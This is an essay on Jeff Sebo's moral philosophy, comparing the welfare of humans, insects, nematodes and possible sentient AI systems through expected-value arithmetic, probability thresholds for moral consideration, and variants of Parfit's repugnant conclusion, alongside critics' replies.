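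In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) assumes that animals with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare. A more complex neural system for pleasure and pain plausibly allows more of both at any one time, and a longer life allows more of both in total. Which part of the assumption matters depends on the decision. A tortoise's long life is irrelevant if we are comparing an hour of its pain with an hour of a rat's, but it could matter a great deal if we are deciding which of them should live.

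Sebo warns that capacity for welfare is unlikely to be a simple function of neuron counts or life spans. A person has about 86 billion neurons, so if we assume an insect has 200,000, weighing by neuron count would make one person count for as much as 430,000 insects. But an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and few people would conclude that a headache is three times as bad for an elephant as for a person. We need to know how the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and pain work, and we don't even know whether insects have such parts.

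### Comparing an animal with an AI system

These difficulties become worse when one of the beings is not an animal. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2024) discuss comparing the welfare of beings made of different materials, such as a carbon-based animal and a silicon-based robot. Bob Fischer, a philosopher, had worked on comparing animals' welfare at the research organization Rethink Priorities. He and Sebo call the new comparisons "important, difficult, and potentially tractable". They are important because the world might soon contain vast numbers of sentient beings of both kinds, and people will have to decide between their interests.

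It is difficult to decide how much weight to give an AI system because it lacks features that humans, rats and even insects share. A biologist who wants to know how much a rat suffers can look at nerves that resemble our own and behavior that evolved for similar purposes. An AI system has no neurons to count. Its owner can pause it, copy it or run it faster, so it isn't obvious how long its life is or how long a pain would last. A language model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence too, since developers train it on enormous amounts of human writing about pain. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience, therefore recommends looking at how a system works instead of relying on its behavior.

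Fischer and Sebo think there may be ways around these problems, and call for research to find out. If there aren't, people will need methods for making good decisions without the comparison. For now, the expected value principle has a serious gap, because we might agree that a system has a 1 percent chance of being sentient and still not know whether to multiply that by the welfare of a beetle or of a person.

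It is possible to argue that an AI system deserves *some* consideration without settling how much. Sebo and Long do this in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), which Sebo wrote with the philosopher Robert Long. Their argument is short:

1. People have a duty to extend moral consideration to any being that has a non-negligible chance, given the evidence, of being conscious.
2. By 2030, some AI systems will have such a chance.
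3. Therefore, people will have a duty to extend moral consideration to some AI systems by 2030.

They add that people should start preparing now to carry out the duty when it arrives. They count a chance of one in a thousand as non-negligible. To support the second premise, they consider features that scientists and philosophers have proposed as necessary for consciousness, such as a biological body, agency, or a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout the system. For each feature, they ask how likely it is to be necessary and how likely AI systems are to lack it. They argue that anyone who puts the overall chance below one in a thousand has to be very confident about several disputed questions at once.

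To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a skeptic is 80 percent sure that consciousness requires a living body, which no AI system will have. That leaves a 20 percent chance that it doesn't. Suppose she also considers five other features, and for each one is 80 percent sure that it is necessary and 80 percent sure that AI systems will lack it. Each feature then has a 64 percent chance of ruling AI systems out, and a 36 percent chance of not doing so. If the features are independent, the chance that none of them rules AI systems out is 0.2 × 0.36⁵, or about 0.12 percent. That puts even this skeptic just above the threshold, but adding a sixth such feature would lower the figure to 0.04 percent, which is below it.

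The second premise therefore seems weaker. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 800 from one in 2,300, yet the conclusion depends on which is right. The features also aren't really independent. A skeptic who is wrong about living bodies may well be wrong about other features for the same reason, which would raise the figure. But a system that passed every test on her list might still lack something nobody has thought of, which would lower it.

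A classical utilitarian must also estimate the chance that a conscious being is sentient. A system might have something like visual experience but feel no pleasure or pain, and on a hedonist view nothing could then go well or badly for it. If the skeptic who puts the chance of consciousness at 0.12 percent thinks a conscious AI system has an even chance of being sentient, her probability that the system is sentient is 0.06 percent, which is below the threshold.

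Sebo's wider view of why a being might matter offers a way back above the threshold. In an interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, he said that AI systems might matter because they are conscious, sentient or agents, or for some other reason. Suppose the skeptic thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a system with goals of its own matters even if it feels nothing. Its chance of mattering is then a little over 1 percent, well above the threshold. This reasoning works only for someone who has doubts about hedonism. According to Sebo, Birch has expressed doubt about arguments that combine uncertainty about ethics with uncertainty about minds in this way, although Birch has co-written work that uses one.

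### The one-in-a-thousand threshold

In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo applies the same threshold to every kind of being. He argues that people should give a being at least some consideration in decisions that affect it if there is at least a one in a thousand chance that it matters for its own sake. He thinks that all vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems meet this threshold, and he takes seriously the possibility that plants, microbes and current AI systems meet it too. He says the book is more moderate than his own views. He leaves open whether a being with a one in a million chance should count, and whether beings with a higher chance should count for more. Sebo returned to the subject in the article *What if the Bar for Moral Standing Is Low?* (2025).

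Sebo gives insects and future AI systems at least a one in a thousand chance of being sentient because the questions are important and difficult. Difficulty is a good reason to avoid extreme confidence. But insects aren't any more likely to be sentient because a mistake about them would be terrible. That gives us a reason to act carefully at a given probability, which the threshold already allows for, so Sebo counts importance twice if he also uses it to raise the probability.

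The threshold also fits awkwardly with expected value. Suppose one being has a 0.09 percent chance of being sentient and would lose 10,000 units of welfare if it were, while another has a 0.11 percent chance and would lose 100. The expected losses are 9 units and 0.11 units, but a strict threshold lets people ignore the first being and requires them to consider the second. A classical utilitarian could accept the threshold only as a practical rule, not as a theory of what matters, on the grounds that people handle tiny probabilities badly and have to stop considering them at some point.

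Birch gives no figure in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), but Sebo thinks Birch has a higher one in mind. Birch regards octopuses, crabs and some insects as "sentience candidates", meaning there is a realistic possibility that they are sentient and people should take precautions. He puts spiders, nematodes and insect larvae in a separate group that needs more research first. Part of the disagreement may be verbal, since when Sebo says a being merits consideration, he sometimes means only that people should do more research.

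The legal scholar John Danaher makes a more direct challenge in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* (2023). He names Sebo among those who believe that wrongly excluding a being is much worse than wrongly including one. Danaher thinks the reverse may be true for AI systems, because time and money spent on a machine that feels nothing can't go to people who need them. Some philosophers hope that caring about machines would make people more compassionate in general, as parents may find they have more love to give after a second child. Danaher replies that a second child still leaves less time for the first.

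Danaher's main evidence is a study in which Joshua Rottman and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to place family members, strangers, animals and parts of nature at different distances from the center of their moral concern. About a third placed animals and nature ahead of stigmatized groups of people. Their total concern was about the same as everyone else's, which suggests that people who care more about nature care less about some humans. But the researchers compared different people and didn't follow anyone whose concern was growing. They also didn't ask about AI, and Danaher warns against reading too much into the study.

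Danaher assumes that including an AI system means giving it something close to human status, with a right to exist and a right not to be harmed. He accepts that his argument is much less persuasive if the status is very low. His argument therefore counts more against the precautionary principle, which treats a doubtful being as fully sentient, than against Sebo's threshold. He also points out that developers could avoid the risk of mistreating sentient machines by not building machines whose status is in doubt, though he isn't sure anyone could stop them. Beetles will exist whatever we decide, so we don't have that option with them.

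*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a 2025 review of Sebo's and Birch's books and one by Webb Keane, describes Sebo's and Birch's principles as apparently radical if we take them at face value, though "some consideration" may sound undemanding. Even considering a being takes time. If the beetle in the pantry had only a one in a thousand chance of being sentient, its expected loss from the poison would be 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 units. If a minute of the woman's time was worth 0.05 units to her, she would lose more by spending it thinking about the beetle than the beetle could expect to gain. She would do better to follow a simple habit, such as carrying insects outside when it is easy, and leave the estimates to researchers and regulators, whose decisions affect far more than one beetle.

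## Comparing populations of insects, microbes and AI systems

A single beetle with a small expected weight will rarely change what a person ought to do, but the combined weight of many beetles might. John and Sebo give a range of 10^18 to 10^22 wild invertebrates, or 125 million to 1.25 trillion for each of the roughly eight billion people on Earth. They don't weigh these populations against humanity. They end by predicting that artificial minds will add even more numerous and varied beings, which they expect to aggravate two problems that consequentialists already have with animals: nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act, and a duty to so many beings could demand more than people are able to give. They want people to work out practical rules before there is "another moral tragedy on the scale of factory farming", though they propose none for AI.

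Sebo compared populations of insects, microbes and AI systems in his 2023 article *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, published in *Ethics, Policy & Environment*. He again assumed classical utilitarianism, on which how much a population matters morally depends on the total welfare it has at stake.

### How much is at stake for insects

The figures for a rough sum come from *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, which the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published in the journal *Ethics* in April 2026. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to decide which precautions are worth their cost. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a panel that gives each species seats in proportion to its population, its chance of sentience and its degree of sentience. They assume 10^19 insects, a 10 percent chance that insects are sentient, and a millionth of a human's sentience for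 each. If we treat that last figure as an insect's moral weight, the total is:

10^19 × 0.1 × 10^−6 = 10^12

That is a trillion human equivalents, or 125 for every living person, so insects would hold more than a hundred seats for every human seat. The two populations count equally when *p* × 10^19 × 10^−6 = 8 × 10^9, which gives *p* = 0.0008, or about one chance in 1,250.

| Chance that insects are sentient | Human equivalents | Compared with eight billion people |
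|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 × 10^12 | 500 times as many |
| 10% | 10^12 | 125 times as many |
| 0.1% | 10^10 | 1.25 times as many |
| 0.08% | 8 × 10^9 | Equal |
| 0.01% | 10^9 | One eighth as many |

Sebo's own estimate is 20 to 40 percent, according to *What's more likely to be sentient* (2026), a Vox interview by Sigal Samuel. Even his threshold of one in a thousand is above the break-even point. On these figures, anyone who thinks insects barely qualify for "some consideration" has to give them more weight collectively than humanity.

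The weight of a millionth is little more than a guess. If an insect's weight were a billionth of a person's, insects would count for as much as one eighth of humanity, even at a 10 percent chance of sentience. The trillion is also an average of two different possibilities. If, for simplicity, either all insects are sentient or none are, there is a 10 percent chance that they amount to ten trillion human equivalents and a 90 percent chance that they amount to nothing. Someone who makes sacrifices for insects because of this calculation will probably have made them for nothing. A utilitarian who goes by expected value accepts that, much as a homeowner accepts that she will probably never claim on her fire insurance.

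The sum measures how much welfare is at stake, but not whether that welfare is positive or negative. A policy that raised the number of insects by 1 percent would add ten billion human equivalents. If each contributes one unit of welfare when insects have good lives and minus one when they have bad lives, the policy adds ten billion units if good lives are certain. At even odds, its expected value is zero. If there is a 60 percent chance that insect lives are bad, the policy is expected to make the world worse by 0.2 × 10^10, or two billion units. The sum therefore supports a version of the Logic of the Larder, with insects in place of cattle, if insect lives are good, and the Logic of the Logger if they are bad.

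Sebo applies this to climate change. Warmth tends to favor small animals because it lets them spread north and south and makes some larger animals shrink, so a hotter world might contain more small animals and fewer large ones. If small animals have more at stake in total than humans and other large animals, a utilitarian's verdict on that world depends mainly on whether the small animals' lives are good. Sebo mentions the high death rate among their young as one reason for pessimism, and stresses that this scenario is only a possibility.

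### From Parfit's people to Sebo's ants

The idea that numbers can make up for low welfare comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined ten billion or more people who all live extremely well. If total welfare is what matters, some much larger population would be better, even if its members had lives barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

Sebo reaches it in small steps. Population A has a million people with a million units of pleasure each. Population B has two million people with 999,999 units each. Most people would choose B, since everyone is almost as happy and there is nearly twice as much happiness in total. The same reasoning favors four million people with 999,998 units each, then eight million with 999,997, and so on down to a population with one unit each, where the number of people has more than 300,000 digits. Total pleasure rises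 at every step except the last, where it stays the same because the population doubles while each person's pleasure halves.

The rebugnant conclusion replaces the larger human population in Parfit's repugnant conclusion with ants. Other things being equal, we should create ants rather than humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total. The ant population can be far smaller than Parfit's. If each ant had a millionth of a person's welfare, 8 × 10^15 ants would match eight billion people. That is less than a thousandth of the insects that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong assume are alive today. Parfit's enormous population could never exist, so we can treat it as only a test of theories, which is harder to do with the ants.

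Real insects may have bad lives, in which case creating more of them would not be an improvement. Schwitzgebel avoids this complication in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025) by borrowing an example from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a character engineers gnats that spend their few hours of adult life in intense joy. Schwitzgebel supposes that we could produce a hundred million of these "yayflies" a day with the resources that sustain one person, that a person lives 100,000 days, and that each fly enjoys a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. He gives the flies only a 0.1 percent chance of sentience. Over one human lifetime, the expected pleasure is 0.001 × 10^8 × 10^5 × 10^−6 = 10^4, or ten thousand human lifetimes' worth. (Schwitzgebel says a thousand, but his figures multiply to ten thousand.) He invites anyone who finds this unacceptable to consider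 whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken.

### Pascal's bugging

Sebo thinks the real test for utilitarians is a being whose chance of sentience is far below 0.1 percent, such as one in a hundred million. He adapts a puzzle that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. A mugger asks you for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. You should refuse unless you think there is at least an even chance that he will keep his word. If he then promises $10 million, a one in a million chance is enough. If his offers grow faster than your confidence in him shrinks, he will eventually name a sum so large that, under standard decision theory, you should pay.

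Pascal's bugging replaces the vast sum of money in Pascal's mugging with a vast population of microscopic organisms. Each organism is very unlikely to be sentient and would have very little welfare if it were, but enough of them could still outweigh everyone else. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about the far future, where a tiny chance of creating an enormous number of happy people might outweigh a near-certain benefit to people alive now. Sebo points out that the arithmetic is the same whether the doubt is about existence, as with future people, or about sentience, as with microbes alive now, and that both doubts can apply to microbes that might exist one day.

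Sebo's best candidates are nematodes, which have about 300 neurons each. He cites an informal estimate of 10^23 to 10^24 neurons on Earth, most of them spread roughly evenly among small land arthropods, fish and nematodes. If nematodes have a third of the total, there are roughly 10^20 to 10^21 of them. If we take the higher number and weigh nematodes by neuron count, despite Sebo's warnings about that method, one person counts the same as about 287 million nematodes. All nematodes together would then equal about 3.5 trillion humans if they were certainly sentient. At a 1 percent chance of sentience, their expected weight is 35 billion human equivalents, more than four times the human population. At a chance of one in a hundred million, it is 35,000.

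At least on these assumptions, nematodes would need a chance of about 0.2 percent to match humanity, so extremely small probabilities don't seem to give them priority. Sebo allows for this reply, and finds it more plausible that microbes have low expected welfare than that they have none. But the reply depends on the size of the population, which could be far larger in the future.

### A future of artificial minds

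Sebo's example of such a population is made up of artificial minds. Earth should remain habitable for at least a billion years, so humanity has time to spread to other planets and into space if it survives the coming centuries. Utilitarians who wanted to fill space with happy beings could build space stations and make other planets habitable for humans and animals. They could also build large solar-powered networks of artificial minds that feel pleasure. Sebo thinks the networks could plausibly support a much larger population with much better lives, and cites an unpublished manuscript by John for this. He imagines that utilitarians would start with both, partly to guard against extinction, and might later concentrate on artificial minds.

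Each artificial mind might be less likely to be sentient than an animal and have less welfare if it were, but the size of the population could make up for both. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a planet covered in server farms, with a modest number of humans working as janitors and a 1 percent chance that the servers house a hundred trillion blissful AI systems. If each system would have as much welfare as a person, its expected weight is 0.01 of a person's, and the whole population comes to 10^12 human equivalents, the same total as for today's insects. This result depends mostly on the assumption about welfare, and nobody yet knows how to compare a server's pleasure with a person's.

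Artificial minds might also have far more welfare than people. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gets so much happiness from resources that utilitarians would have to give it everyone else's resources. A few enormous AI systems could be in that position. Sebo thinks the best future population will probably contain either many more beings who are much smaller than us or far fewer who are much larger. He adds that a world full of humans would look like the repugnant conclusion to the larger beings and like a world of utility monsters to the smaller ones.

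None of this requires current AI systems to be sentient. Sebo told Vox that an ant is more likely to be sentient than ChatGPT, though he expects near-future AI systems to be more likely candidates than current ones. He wants companies to assess their models and prepare policies now, because people built industries around animals before they took animal sentience seriously, and those industries are hard to change.

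### What a utilitarian could give up

A philosopher can escape these conclusions by rejecting part of classical utilitarianism or of the decision theory that goes with it. Sebo lists four options:

- Rejecting hedonism might allow us to deny that an ant's welfare and a person's are comparable at all. We would then have no total in which ants could outweigh people, but we would also lose a straightforward way to weigh a chicken's suffering against a diner's enjoyment.
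- Rejecting totalism means that the world with the most pleasure need not be the best one.
- Rejecting maximization means that we need not bring about the best world. The ant world would still be better than the human one, but we would do nothing wrong by choosing the human one.
- Ignoring extremely small probabilities blocks Pascal's bugging. It doesn't help with insects if their chance of sentience is 10 percent.

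The alternatives to totalism have similar problems. Sebo asks us to imagine a world in which insects have the most welfare in total, a few advanced AI systems have the most on average, and humans are in between on both counts. A totalist would give priority to the insects and an averagist to the AI systems, so neither would put humans first. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) define the repugnant conclusion more broadly than Parfit did and prove that every plausible way of ranking populations implies some version of it. If they are right, the fact that a theory implies a version of the conclusion can't be a decisive reason to prefer another plausible theory. Sebo and 28 co-authors, including Spears and Zuber, also hold in a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion*, that an adequate theory of population ethics doesn't have to avoid the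 conclusion.

Sebo would rather accept the repugnant conclusion than give up these parts of utilitarianism. He argues that self-interest, prejudice for our own species and a poor intuition for large numbers would make the conclusion seem absurd to us even if it were true. This is a reason to trust our reaction less, but not evidence that the conclusion is right, since the same argument could be made for many other claims that put humans last.

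### Why Sebo still puts humans first for now

Sebo doubts that utilitarians will have to give priority to creating insects in practice any time soon. We know roughly how to bring more humans into existence and give them good lives. We could easily produce more insects, but we don't know how to give them good lives when most of their young die almost at once. Also, humanity's survival may determine how many sentient beings ever exist and how well they live, so helping humans now could do more for insects and AI systems in the long run. Sebo admits that this replaces one surprising conclusion with another, because humans would matter mainly as a means to a future full of other beings. Finally, he thinks the mixed moral rules he and John recommend may forbid relying entirely on a utilitarian calculation.

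His approach has the same structure as the 2020 chapter's, but the practical considerations now favor a different side. In the chapter, the indirect effects of eating meat count against something humans enjoy, whereas the main indirect effect in the 2023 article, on humanity's chances of survival, counts in favor of spending on humans. Sebo calls the points about tractability and indirect effects plausible but not decisive, because people may learn how to help small animals on a large scale. His restraint is therefore provisional, which makes it more like John and Sebo's rejection of destroying habitat "at present" than their firm rule against eating animals.

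In their review of *The Moral Circle*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that Sebo concedes more to common sense than his principles allow. Sebo recommends policies that benefit humans and nonhumans alike, with some sacrifices for nonhumans "while still meeting our own needs". The reviewers ask why he assumes we may meet our own needs first if fish and insects collectively matter far more than we do. They compare his advice to telling a murderous slave owner to beat and lynch his slaves slightly less often. Gentle advice might work best with some slave owners, they say, but it isn't entirely frank. Neither reviewer endorses the radical view, though one is tempted by it and the other would sooner revise any principle that leads to it.

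They also complain that the book gives no guidance on whether to let a runaway trolley kill a human stranger or ten million ants. On their imaginary panel's figures, the ants' total expected weight is 10^7 × 0.1 × 10^−6 = 1, the same as the stranger's. If those figures also reflect what each would lose by dying, a utilitarian who ignored indirect effects could save either the stranger or the ants.

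Sebo has a good reply about the use of resources. He told Vox that people in other countries and future generations also have interests that outweigh ours in total, yet we may still give ourselves some priority, because we have closer ties to the people around us and know better how to help them. For insects, he recommends increasing our care gradually while we build the knowledge, capacity and political will to do more. A calculation shows how much the priority for humans over insects depends on our present ignorance. Suppose some budget could remove 1 percent of all human suffering. If human and insect suffering are proportional to their total weights, the same budget would do as much good by removing 0.008 percent of insect suffering. Nobody knows how to do even that reliably, so it makes sense to spend most of the money on humans. But a utilitarian who cited this ignorance and did nothing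 to reduce it would deserve the comparison with the slave owner's adviser. Modest progress could change the answer, which is a strong reason to pay for research on insect welfare now.

Sebo is also more open about the long run than the objection suggests. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong quote his statement in *The Moral Circle* that "we might have a duty" to devote most of our resources to nonhumans once we can do so sustainably. He also foresees a world in which humans live mainly in service of others. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that he never describes that world, and their janitors on the planet of server farms are one attempt to describe it.

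The trolley case is harder for Sebo because anyone who can pull a lever knows how to save the ants. Only the mixed rules and the indirect effects can still favor the stranger. Sebo could argue that people who let a stranger die to save an anthill would soon stop trusting one another, which would also be bad for insects, since they depend on humans for any help they get. That seems a plausible defense of saving the stranger when the expected weights are equal. But ten billion ants on the track would have the expected weight of a thousand people, and he would need a much larger indirect effect to justify the same choice.
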